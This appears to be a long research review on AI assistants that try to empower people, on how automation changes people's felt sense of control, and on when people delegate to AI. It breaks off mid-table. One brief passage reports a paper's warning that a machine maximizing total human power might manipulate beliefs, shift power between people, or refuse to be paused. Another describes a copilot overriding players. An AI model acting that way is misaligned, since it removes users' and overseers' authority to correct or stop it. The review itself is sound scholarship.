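Empowerment can be high even when the agent gets the wrong result, too. Suppose there are two flights and the agent confuses them one time in ten, which leaves the traveller with about 0.53 bits. If the agent confuses them every time, empowerment returns to 1 bit, because the request again fully determines the flight. But unless the traveller notices and asks for the flight they don't want, they will always end up on the wrong plane.

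### Assistants that try to empower people

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without working out the person's goal. They describe a person in a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person through or clear a path and let them walk. Clearing the path gives the person more places to go, whereas being carried leaves them passive.

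In one simulation, a person stood in the middle of a grid with a block on every side. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal always succeeded when it had two candidate goals, one of them correct, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When it treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time, sometimes because it put a block on the goal itself. An assistant that tried to empower the person, without inferring the goal, always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps.

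Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. Each person flew with two AI copilots that could not see the site. Both had learned from rewards for successful landings, but one also received a bonus for keeping many final positions within reach, a quick substitute for calculating empowerment. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% with the other.

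Players rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowering copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that the empowering copilot kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the sideways thrusters. Their reach clearly increased, but it is uncertain whether they felt more in control. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which keeps every landing site available but prevents the player from landing.

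Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed the measure from the most influence a person could have to the influence they have when behaving as they normally do. This "effective empowerment" is easier to estimate in complicated settings. In one kitchen of the cooking game *Overcooked*, simulated people scored 91 with the paper's assistant and 69 with one that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward people obtain. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world, but almost nobody's goals are spread this way.

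Members of the same group later built an assistant for programmers, described in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). They reason that someone typing routine code has little influence on the result, because the next lines are predictable. They trained a language model to write only the predictable code and stop where prediction becomes difficult, since that is probably where the programmer has a choice to make.

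Eighteen people worked on a programming problem alone, then with this assistant and with an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, in random order. Fourteen preferred the new assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of the text they accepted from it. It also interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were roughly half as long.

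This is good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves the decisions to them, but weaker evidence about how much they got done, because Ellis and colleagues tested that mainly with a second language model simulating the programmer. All the problems came from programming competitions. Leaving predictable code to the assistant also isn't always safe, because mistakes that most programmers make are predictable too.

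### Options that nobody wants

Du's copilot hovered, which kept options open at the expense of the player's goal. Myers and colleagues consider this the main risk of maximising empowerment. They point out that a couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a robot that maximises a person's empowerment blocks the person's goals. The person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. The robot can let the person pursue the goals, or it can block them and turn on a board of seven useless switches. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9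 bits. With real help, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. The robot therefore chooses the switches, and adding more switches or steps widens the gap.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting goals instead. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, discounted for delay. They then raise each discounted probability to a power above 1, preferably 2, add the results and take the base-2 logarithm. With a power of 2, two goals that the person is certain to attain give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50% chance give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. A few reliable options can therefore count for more than many doubtful ones. The useless switches add nothing unless flipping them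 is one of the goals.

That fixes the problem with the switches, but somebody has to write the list. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for people who reason imperfectly. The original measure does not, so it gives a traveller who can choose among 1,024 flights 10 bits of empowerment, even if they would give up after the first page. Neither measure includes the pleasure of choosing, and both can count options that exist only while the machine is running. Researchers could estimate how much skill people retain by recalculating either measure without the machine. The lander and programming studies measured performance with the assistants switched on.

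### Helping one person at another's expense

The models so far include one person, or one person and an employer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. In its example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. The assistant can have this effect without any information about what the others want.

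To measure the effect, they generated 400 small grid worlds in which a user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals while an assistant moves boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander counted as disempowered if their actions had less influence than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

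| What the assistant can do | Worlds with a disempowered bystander: assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Worlds with a disempowered bystander: assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The ability to freeze the bystander made a large difference to the harm only when the assistant was pursuing the user's inferred goal, perhaps because a moving bystander got in the way. The comparison may understate the harm in the last row, since an assistant acting at random would also sometimes freeze the bystander. In some worlds the assistant harmed the bystander by leaving them trapped in a corner, because freeing them did not help the user.

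The simulated people never adapted, whereas a real colleague who kept losing the meeting room would complain or get an assistant too. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 worlds where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

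Adding the two together treats a bit for one person as equal to a bit for the other. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people who have little power, and don't let one person's gains offset certain losses for another. But with any total, the machine makes trade-offs that people may not have agreed to. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) warns that a machine maximizing such a total might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power between people, or sometimes refuse to be paused. The paper leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, because they would occur only when they increased human power overall. Even then, a user whose machine refused to pause would have lost authority over it.

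## Experiments on the feeling of control

The *Lunar Lander* experiment did not show whether the more helpful copilot also made players feel more in control. Since 2012, psychologists have measured how that feeling changes when a machine takes over part of a task. In some experiments the feeling weakened with each increase in automation, while in others a little help strengthened it.

### Two ways to measure felt control

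The simplest method is to ask participants after a task how much control they felt they had, often on a five- or seven-point scale. Because they give the rating afterwards, they can infer it from how things turned out. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice that conditions differ also tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control throughout.

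The other main method infers the feeling of control from how people judge time, without asking them about control. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and two colleagues reported that when people press a key and a tone follows, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they really are, an effect they named intentional binding. In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. They report where it stood when they pressed the key or, in other trials, when they heard the tone, which comes a quarter of a second after the press. Compared with trials in which the press or the tone occurs alone, the press seems later and the tone earlier. When a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seem further apart than they are.

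Researchers who study machines mostly use a simpler method, asking people to estimate the interval between an action and its effect. They take a shorter estimate as a sign that the person felt more in control. People have little reason to adjust their estimates to please the experimenter, but the estimates are noisy, so an experiment needs many of them.

Psychologists disagree about what binding shows. The original view is that it occurs because people intended the action, while a rival view is that it occurs because they judge that one event caused another, whoever started it. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* cites evidence that binding in children aged 4 to 11 was about as strong when a machine started the chain of events as when the child did, though some studies of adults find more binding for a person's own actions. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*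 refers to recent experiments that found comparable binding without any intended action, and adds that where intention did matter, its effect was rather small. If the rival view is right, a short estimate of the time between two events is evidence that a person judged one to have caused the other, which is different from feeling in control.

The two measures, binding and ratings, also often disagree. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, found that people with stronger binding did not give higher ratings. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, varied how reliably a virtual hand had earlier followed people's movements, and in some conditions this moved binding and ratings in opposite directions. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual-reality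 study from 2026, found that binding and ratings were related in only one of six conditions, in which people moved by themselves and the effect came a fifth of a second later.

### A flight task with four levels of automation

The first experiment to apply these measures to a complex machine used a flight simulator. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, recruited 13 people with no particular flying skill from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The participants watched an aircraft follow its route until the system warned of another aircraft in its path. The aircraft then had to change heading, and the researchers varied how much of this task they left to the participant and how much they automated.

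| Level of automation | What the participant did after the warning |
|---|---|
| Full operator control | Chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it |
| Automatic decision | Set the heading that the system displayed and pressed the button |
| Automatic decision and setting | Pressed the button |
| Full automation | Watched |

Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds after the button press, a message reported whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. Participants estimated this delay after every trial. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

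With each step of automation, the delay seemed longer and the rating fell. Within individuals, the correlation between the two measures across the four levels averaged −0.84. This is compatible with Dewey and Knoblich's result, because a change in the task can shift both measures in everyone even if the people with the strongest binding do not give the highest ratings.

The first three levels are the most informative because they all ended with the same button press. Participants at the third level, much like a traveller who approves the flight an agent has picked, felt less control than participants who had chosen the heading themselves. The loss must therefore come from what they no longer did before pressing the button.

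The results at the fourth level, full automation, are harder to interpret. Participants pressed nothing and instead timed the delay from a green light and a sound, so their longer estimates may only reflect the absence of any action. Automation also made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds, although binding in other experiments usually appears at even shorter delays. The ratings may reflect who carried out the manoeuvre more than how it felt, because someone who only watched can hardly claim to have caused it.

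### Hidden help with a joystick

For *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) ran two experiments, each with 30 people, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. Participants were not told that a computer reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a fixed percentage, or sometimes increased it instead. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt and how well they had done.

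| Change in tracking error | Felt control, compared with manual steering | Rated performance, compared with manual steering |
|---|---|---|
| 66% larger | Lower | Lower |
| 33% larger | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% smaller | Higher | Higher |
| 66% smaller | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% or 90% smaller | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% smaller | Lower | Higher |
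| No error (full automation) | Lower | Higher |

Ueda and colleagues summarise their results as felt control growing with automation and declining beyond 90%. But the growth stopped early, since control ratings were significantly higher than for manual steering only at 33% automation. More strikingly, people still reported about as much control at 90% as when they did everything themselves, even though a joystick movement that would normally have shifted the cursor by 100 pixels shifted it by 10. With 30 people, the study could have missed a small drop in ratings, but not one close to nine tenths.

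Ueda and colleagues explain the turning point with the comparator model, a long-standing theory that people feel in control when what happens matches what they predicted from their own movements. With a little help, the mismatch is too small to detect, and people credit themselves with the better result. With 95% help, the cursor stays on target whatever they do, and they stop believing they are causing this. Under full automation, where tracking was perfect, they reported about as little control as when the computer made their errors 66% larger.

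### Why the results differ

The joystick and flight tasks differ in several ways, any of which might explain their conflicting results. For example, people with the joystick steered the whole time, while people in the simulator gave one command and waited, so continuous action might protect the feeling of control.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reports a test of this in which 24 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a small can. A computer blended the direction each person pushed with the direction straight to the can, and the robot's share of the blend ranged from 0 to 1. The arm moved only while the person was pushing, so even when the robot's share was 1, people still decided when it moved. They then rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Ratings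 of all four fell as the robot's share rose, with the clearest differences in the middle of the range, so steering continuously is evidently not enough to preserve the feeling of control.

Knowing about help may reduce felt control, but it doesn't always. Collier's participants knew that the robot was assisting them, and most could tell which of two trials had more assistance once the shares differed by 0.2. However, in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian describe an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which felt control increased with assistance even after people had learned that the assistance was the reason for their better results. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, report a more mixed result from an experiment in which a computer helped people to point a mouse at a target.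 The participants knew about the help and still showed binding when it was mild, but the effect dropped significantly when the help was medium or strong.

Better performance is a third candidate, with direct support. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked people to steer a dot into a square as quickly as possible with two keys. When the computer ignored their wrong key presses, they did better and felt more in control, even though it ignored a large proportion of their commands. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, made success largely a matter of luck. Their target switched unpredictably between white and blue, and a trial succeeded only if the dot arrived while the target was white. People reported more control over the dot after successes than after failures, even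 though steering it had felt almost the same in both cases.

With the robot arm, the more help people had, the shorter the arm's path and the lower their ratings of control. Across 120 trials, higher ratings went with longer paths (r = 0.52). This correlation doesn't show that doing well makes people feel less in control, because the amount of help affected both the path and the ratings. It is also doubtful that people saw a shorter path as doing better. They wanted to reach the can, and a slightly crooked route still got them there. In the joystick task, by contrast, success depended on the distance from the centre, which people could see all the time.

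The results fit together best if felt control depends both on whether people get the result they wanted and on whether the machine visibly does what they told it to do. Small corrections improve the result without obviously departing from the command. Collier's robot could pull the arm in a direction the person had not chosen, and ratings tended to be low when the angle between the command and the movement was large. A further experiment described by Pagliari and colleagues also fits this account. A semi-automatic system that blended an ideal path with the operator's own kept felt control about as high as manual operation did, but help aimed directly at the goal greatly reduced it. In the flight simulator, once the system chose the heading, participants had no choice of their own for the manoeuvre to match.

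On this account, 90% is not a general limit. Ueda and colleagues suggest that the limit might be higher for a tanker, which responds so slowly that its pilot cannot easily tell what the last turn of the wheel did. The limit was evidently lower for the robot arm. A proper test would use one task and vary how well people perform separately from how visibly the machine departs from their commands.

### Giving instructions to a computer

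A person who uses a booking agent gives an instruction rather than steering, and the result comes later, after the agent has acted. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studies a very simple version of this situation. It builds on *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014), in which one person (the leader) signalled to another (the follower) to press a button. Leaders showed binding for the follower's button press, but neither leaders nor followers showed it for the effect of the press.

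Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. Their first experiment ran online, and they analysed data from 35 people. A key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In one condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the computer followed it. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Participants estimated the interval before the beep, the one before the voice or the one before the movement.

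People underestimated the interval before the beep, which indicates binding. They overestimated the interval before the square moved, and their errors for the voice did not differ significantly from zero. Whether they had chosen the direction made no difference.

The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, removed the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. It also gave people a goal, as a cartoon ghost now moved left or right to win or lose ten points. This time the voice showed binding (an average error of −42 milliseconds), but the ghost's movement did not (+31 milliseconds, just short of significance). Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome.

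Didion and colleagues' analysis is good evidence that the first interval seemed shorter relative to the second, but weaker evidence that people felt agency over one event and none over the other. People's errors depended on how long the interval was, so the researchers used a regression to remove that effect and compared what remained with zero. The remainders from such a regression average about zero over all the trials, so if one interval comes out below zero, the other will tend to come out above it. The researchers analysed the first experiment in the same way, and they report that its uncorrected errors showed a similar pattern.

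After each block of 18 trials in the second experiment, people also judged how much they had caused the ghost to move. Those who had used the arrow keys and won points mostly said they had caused it, while those who had used the space bar mostly said they had not, whether they won or lost. So people judged themselves responsible for an outcome even though they showed no binding for it.

Didion and colleagues attribute this judgement to a specific command and a meaningful outcome. Their data better support the role of the specific command. Every trial in the second experiment involved points, and the first experiment did not ask for a judgement, so no comparison shows what meaning adds. Choosing the ghost's direction with an arrow key, rather than setting off a random one with the space bar, clearly affected the judgements but not the time estimates. This is what one would expect if binding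 reflects causation, because the space bar made the voice speak just as surely as an arrow key did.

The paper recommends that designers add "friction" that makes people stop and think about their responsibility before a computer acts for them. This seems sensible when someone has told an agent to book the 9.40 flight to Lisbon. But if someone asked for "something cheap in May" and approved the only flight shown, friction might make them feel responsible for a choice the agent made.

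### Reliable assistants and risky choices

A machine's accuracy also affects these measures, but the direction of the effect differed between two experiments. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, analysed data from 34 people who had to detect which way a cloud of dots was moving and press a key to avoid it. An assistance system was worse at the task than they were, about as good, or better. In some trials they chose freely, while in others they had to press the key the system had selected. The system displayed its confidence in half the trials. A sound followed each key press, and people estimated the delay between the two.

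Participants underestimated the interval between their action and its outcome, an effect called intentional binding, by an average of 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 127 with the most reliable. This difference appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. When it didn't, binding was stronger for forced choices (156 milliseconds) than for free ones (121).

Binding was stronger when the system dictated people's choice, which is a strong reason not to treat it as a direct measure of felt control. Vantrepotte and colleagues instead connect binding with effort, arguing that people have to pay more attention when they work with an unreliable assistant. They did not measure attention directly, and they left out ratings of control because they thought these might influence how acceptable people said the system was. Participants rated the most reliable system as the most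 useful and satisfying, even though it produced the weakest binding.

Chen and Zhang (2025) used ratings of control in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* and found the reverse. People inflated a balloon on a screen, earned a little money with every pump and lost it all if the balloon burst. In one experiment, 51 people had an assistant that warned them when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. The warning appeared in 20%, 50% or 80% of trials, and people knew which rate applied. Their ratings of control on a seven-point scale rose with the assistant's reliability, from 3.46 at 20% to 3.72 at 50% and 3.91 at 80%.

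Chen and Zhang suggest that the two studies differ because their study varied missed warnings and the other varied false alarms. That doesn't quite describe the dot task, in which the system picked the wrong direction more or less often. A simpler explanation is that the studies measured the feeling of control differently, one by timing a sound and the other by asking participants a question.

In another of their experiments, ratings fell even when the machine took over only a small part of the task. The balloon always inflated by itself once it had started, and the 43 participants could stop it at any moment. The experiment varied only how the inflation started.

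| How inflation started | Average rating of control (1–7) | Average pumps on balloons that did not burst |
|---|---|---|
| The person pressed any key at any time | 5.12 | Not significantly different from the rest |
| The computer named the key, and the person chose the time | 4.58 | 21.7 |
| The computer named the key and gave a two-second limit | 4.10 | 21.2 |
| The balloon started by itself | 3.77 | 20.5 |

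People felt less in control when the computer chose the key for them, even though the choice had no effect on the balloon. They also took slightly less risk as automation increased, at least over the last three rows. In a separate experiment, 55 people stopped after 14.8 pumps on average when the computer did the pumping and after 17.0 when they pumped by hand.

Chen and Zhang argue that automation reduces risk-taking because it reduces felt control. But people rated their control after seeing how the balloon turned out, so the effect could run the other way. Collecting a large sum may have made them feel more in control, as lucky successes did for Oishi's participants. In the reliability experiment, people pumped more when warnings were more likely (37.4 times at 80% versus 32.5 at 20%), but the warning came halfway to the bursting point, so they could use it to judge when pumping became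 dangerous. Waiting for it may have been good use of information rather than a taste for risk, and the number of burst balloons did not differ significantly.

### How much help people want

Robots in the home raise the question of who decides what the machine does. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four versions of a household robot to 21 people, nearly all with some college education, and asked how much agency they would feel with each. A statistical model of the answers gives these ratings on a five-point scale:

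| Robot | Rating |
|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself, as the manufacturer has programmed it | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it by remote control | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator |

In this model, involving a third party lowers the rating by 2.0 points and letting the robot act autonomously lowers it by 0.87, but the two together lower it by less than the sum. An owner can therefore feel as powerless when a stranger fully controls the robot as when it acts autonomously. Much of people's dislike of handing a task to a machine may be a dislike of handing it to anyone. Teaching the robot preserves some of the feeling of control because the user has made the important decisions in advance.

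Preferences depended on what could go wrong. For watering plants and fetching the mail, people mostly preferred one of the two autonomous robots. For fetching medicine after surgery, or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. But they rated only descriptions of the robots. Steering a robot arm is difficult, as the longer paths in Collier's experiment show, and a parent who insists on doing so might prepare a worse snack. Some participants worried about this and ranked the user-controlled robot lower as a result.

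In a second part of Collier and colleagues' study, participants used a dial to set the robot's share of control while they grasped a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. They kept the share at or near one half in 54% of 192 trials, near the maximum in about 20%, and at zero in 5%. This is a small example of the other half of the bidirectional hypothesis, since people could limit the machine's help and most of the time used less than it could offer. But the dial started at one half in every trial, and in two thirds of trials participants didn't touch it during the task. The results may show a preference for shared control, or only that people who are busy with a joystick leave the dial alone. Collier and colleagues also caution against applying their findings directly to people with disabilities, who are the main intended users of such arms and whose sense of agency may differ.

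### Felt control without real control

Participants in the joystick experiment who had 33% help felt more in control than those who steered alone, although they had a third less influence over the cursor. In the dot task, the computer also increased people's sense of control by ignoring some of their commands. An increase in felt control is therefore no evidence that a machine has left people with as much authority as before, let alone more.

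People can also feel less control than they have. Pagliari and colleagues cite experiments in which the mere presence of another person or a robot made people feel less control over events that they alone controlled. Someone who feels this way might give up a decision that was still theirs to make.

A designer could get high ratings of control by hiding the machine's help. Pagliari and colleagues say that such illusions of control are common in human–machine interaction and raise obvious ethical questions, but that they may also keep operators engaged, which helps them notice faults and take over in an emergency. Ueda's recordings give a reason to doubt this benefit. As hidden help increased, people's joystick movements strayed further from the target, and they couldn't see this because the visible cursor stayed close to the centre. If the help had suddenly stopped, the cursor would have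 jumped to wherever the joystick was pointing. Even an engaged operator is poorly placed to take over without knowing how far off course they are.

None of these experiments tested people for longer than a few hours, and participants had little at stake beyond a bonus or a score. The results cannot show whether someone who uses an assistant every day gets used to the loss of control or resents it more. Surveys in which daily chatbot users rate their own agency cover longer experience, but the control people report may differ from the control they have. Researchers could measure that gap in the joystick task only because they had set the percentage of real control themselves. Nobody sets that percentage for a booking agent, so researchers would have to estimate it, for example by changing one detail of a traveller's request and checking whether the agent books a different trip.

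## Experiments on the choice to delegate

In the experiments on felt control, the researchers mostly decided how much the machine did. In everyday life people often decide this themselves, and some turn down help that would earn them more. Those who delegate may not get what they would have chosen, because the machine has to infer what they want from a few instructions or past choices.

### What people pay to keep control

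The economic models of authority left out the control premium, the amount people will give up to keep a decision for themselves. Economists measure it by looking for people who keep control even when they expect to earn less that way.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to measure how much people value control over their own payoff. Participants previewed ten questions from their own quiz and ten from a partner's, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then chose ten times between two bets. One paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly. If participants had cared only about money, they would always have taken the bet with the better estimated chance, and so bet on themselves in 56.4% of their choices. They actually did so in 64.9%, and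 the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

Asking for the estimates first separates the premium from overconfidence, because people who overrate themselves also bet on themselves too often, but they expect to profit from it. In a 2012 working paper with the same title, Owens and colleagues add that more than 80% of participants followed a consistent rule, keeping control as long as it cost less than some fixed amount. The most common amount was zero, but more than a quarter of participants would pay something, and a few preferred to depend on their partner. Giving people more information about the partner did little to reduce the premium, so the premium probably didn't come only from a dislike of the unknown.

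Betting on one's own quiz answer differs slightly from having the right to decide, and Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the value of that right more directly. They paired a principal with an agent, and whoever held the right chose between two versions of a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal stated the lowest effort the agent would have to make for them to hand over the right. At that level of effort, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive to the principal.

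Delegating and keeping control each amounted to a lottery with some chance of a high payoff and some chance of a low one. Later the researchers showed the principals both lotteries, without saying where they came from, and asked what guaranteed payment each was worth. If the right to decide had no value of its own, the two amounts should have been the same. On average, the 69 principals valued the lottery from delegating 16.7% more than the one from keeping control, so they had evidently required a better gamble before they would let someone else decide. About 83% of them valued the lottery from delegating more.

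When Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled too, which suggests that it would persist in decisions about larger sums. The premium was also higher when the principal and the agent wanted similar things, so distrust of the agent's aims doesn't explain it. A traveller might therefore be reluctant to use a booking agent even if the agent shared their tastes exactly.

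In both experiments, principals could delegate only to another person. A principal who does so gives up a right and also becomes subject to someone else's decisions, and Bartling and colleagues could not measure the two separately. People may mind being subject to decisions less when software makes them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) let people report die rolls themselves or delegate the reports to a program, and about half delegated. In two later experiments, 74% of participants said after trying both that they would rather do the task themselves in future. But reporting a die roll is less work than writing instructions for someone else to report it, so this preference may not reflect a desire for control.

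### Belief in the machine's accuracy

People also keep a decision because they think they will do better than the machine. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three kinds of task: checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten items. For each item, people either answered themselves or let an AI answer for them, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures, so that people could easily tell the accuracies apart. These figures don't show how accurate real systems are, since 30% is worse than tossing a coin on a question with two possible answers.

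People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own ability. In a model that included both factors, people whose belief in the AI's accuracy was ten points higher on a 100-point scale had about 21% higher odds of delegating, while people with ten points more self-confidence had about 14% lower odds.

What people believed therefore mattered, and they were slow to revise it. Before each task, they estimated how likely the AI was to get the next answer right, and what they would think after seeing it succeed or fail once. From these answers the researchers worked out how firmly each person held the initial belief, expressed as a number of imagined earlier observations, n. Under Bayes' rule, the belief should then change after each answer by

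(outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far. Someone who starts at 60%, with a belief as firm as if it rested on nine observations, should go up 4 points after a correct first answer or down 6 after a wrong one. Biswas and colleagues found that people moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would mean going up 2 points or down 3. The true shortfall may be smaller, because errors in people's answers to the hypothetical questions would also make the estimate too low.

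Beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. People who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, since the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. But the participants couldn't know that in advance, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, so some carry-over seems sensible.

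The AI's accuracy stayed the same within each task, whereas developers keep replacing the models behind real assistants. Slow revision of beliefs does more harm when the model changes. The formula treats accuracy as fixed, so each new answer counts for less as experience builds up. Suppose a traveller has seen a booking agent succeed in 6 of 20 attempts and believes it works 30% of the time. The developer then releases a version that works 90% of the time, and nine of the next ten bookings succeed. Under the formula, the traveller's estimate should rise to 50%. If they revise it half as much, it will rise to 40%. Someone who knew about the new version and ignored the old record would estimate close to 90% after the same ten bookings.

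A traveller who underrates the agent in this way achieves less than they could with its help, and also limits its influence without ever overruling it. The same slowness to revise one's opinion of an agent can lead to too much delegation when an update makes the agent worse, or when someone moves from a task it does well to one it does badly.

Psychologists were studying the underuse of good algorithms before people had AI agents. In the 2010s, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it even when it forecast better than they did, a tendency that became known as algorithm aversion. They also found that people would use a superior algorithm if they could slightly adjust its result, so a little control may be enough to overcome the aversion. *Don't patronize me!*, a study of why people like to make their own decisions,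 cites this second finding.

Later findings were less one-sided. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Biswas and colleagues discuss work by Richardson and others, which found that one bad algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In Biswas and colleagues' own experiment, people changed their beliefs too little in response to the AI's answers, which doesn't fit a general tendency to overreact to a machine's mistakes.

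### Asking for advice and letting the machine act

Many decisions have no correct answer for judging a machine's accuracy. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which AI advisors people prefer for everyday moral dilemmas. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas, each with replies from three advisors. In one dilemma, the user has to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The table shows the replies to someone who scored higher on caring for others than on achievement, and how often participants chose each advisor across all eight dilemmas.

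| What the advisor shares with the participant | Reply about the party | Share of choices when asking for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that offers an alternative but argues from values they hold. However, they inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Someone who values care above achievement may still want to stay at home and prepare. The advisor meant to disagree with that person would then recommend what they already wanted to do and justify it by appealing to their values.

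The researchers then described new tasks and asked which advisor, if any, people would use. People no longer preferred the advisor that shared only their reasons, and none of the three became a clear favourite. They declined any advisor in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, in 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and in 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting cases used the same six tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job candidates, so the difference between 12% and 38% must come from the advisor's role. The drafting tasks were different, so the 27% is harder to compare.

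People whose values were more lopsided were also more likely to decline advice and drafts, perhaps because they needed less help deciding what mattered to them. All these choices were hypothetical, so nobody faced the consequences of a message an advisor had sent. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat people's choice of an advisor as permission for it to act.

### Showing an AI what one wants, or telling it

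A machine may choose differently from how the person who delegated to it would have chosen. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The instruction allowed this, though the traveller's past bookings might have shown that they wouldn't want such a flight.

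Ellis and Huang compared instructions with past choices in an experiment on gambling. They analysed 267 of the 296 people who completed it, excluding 23 who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions contained no information about their preferences. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI to make similar choices for them. The researchers gave the 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Participants then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare their choices with the AI's.

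| What the AI knew about the person | How often it chose as the person did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
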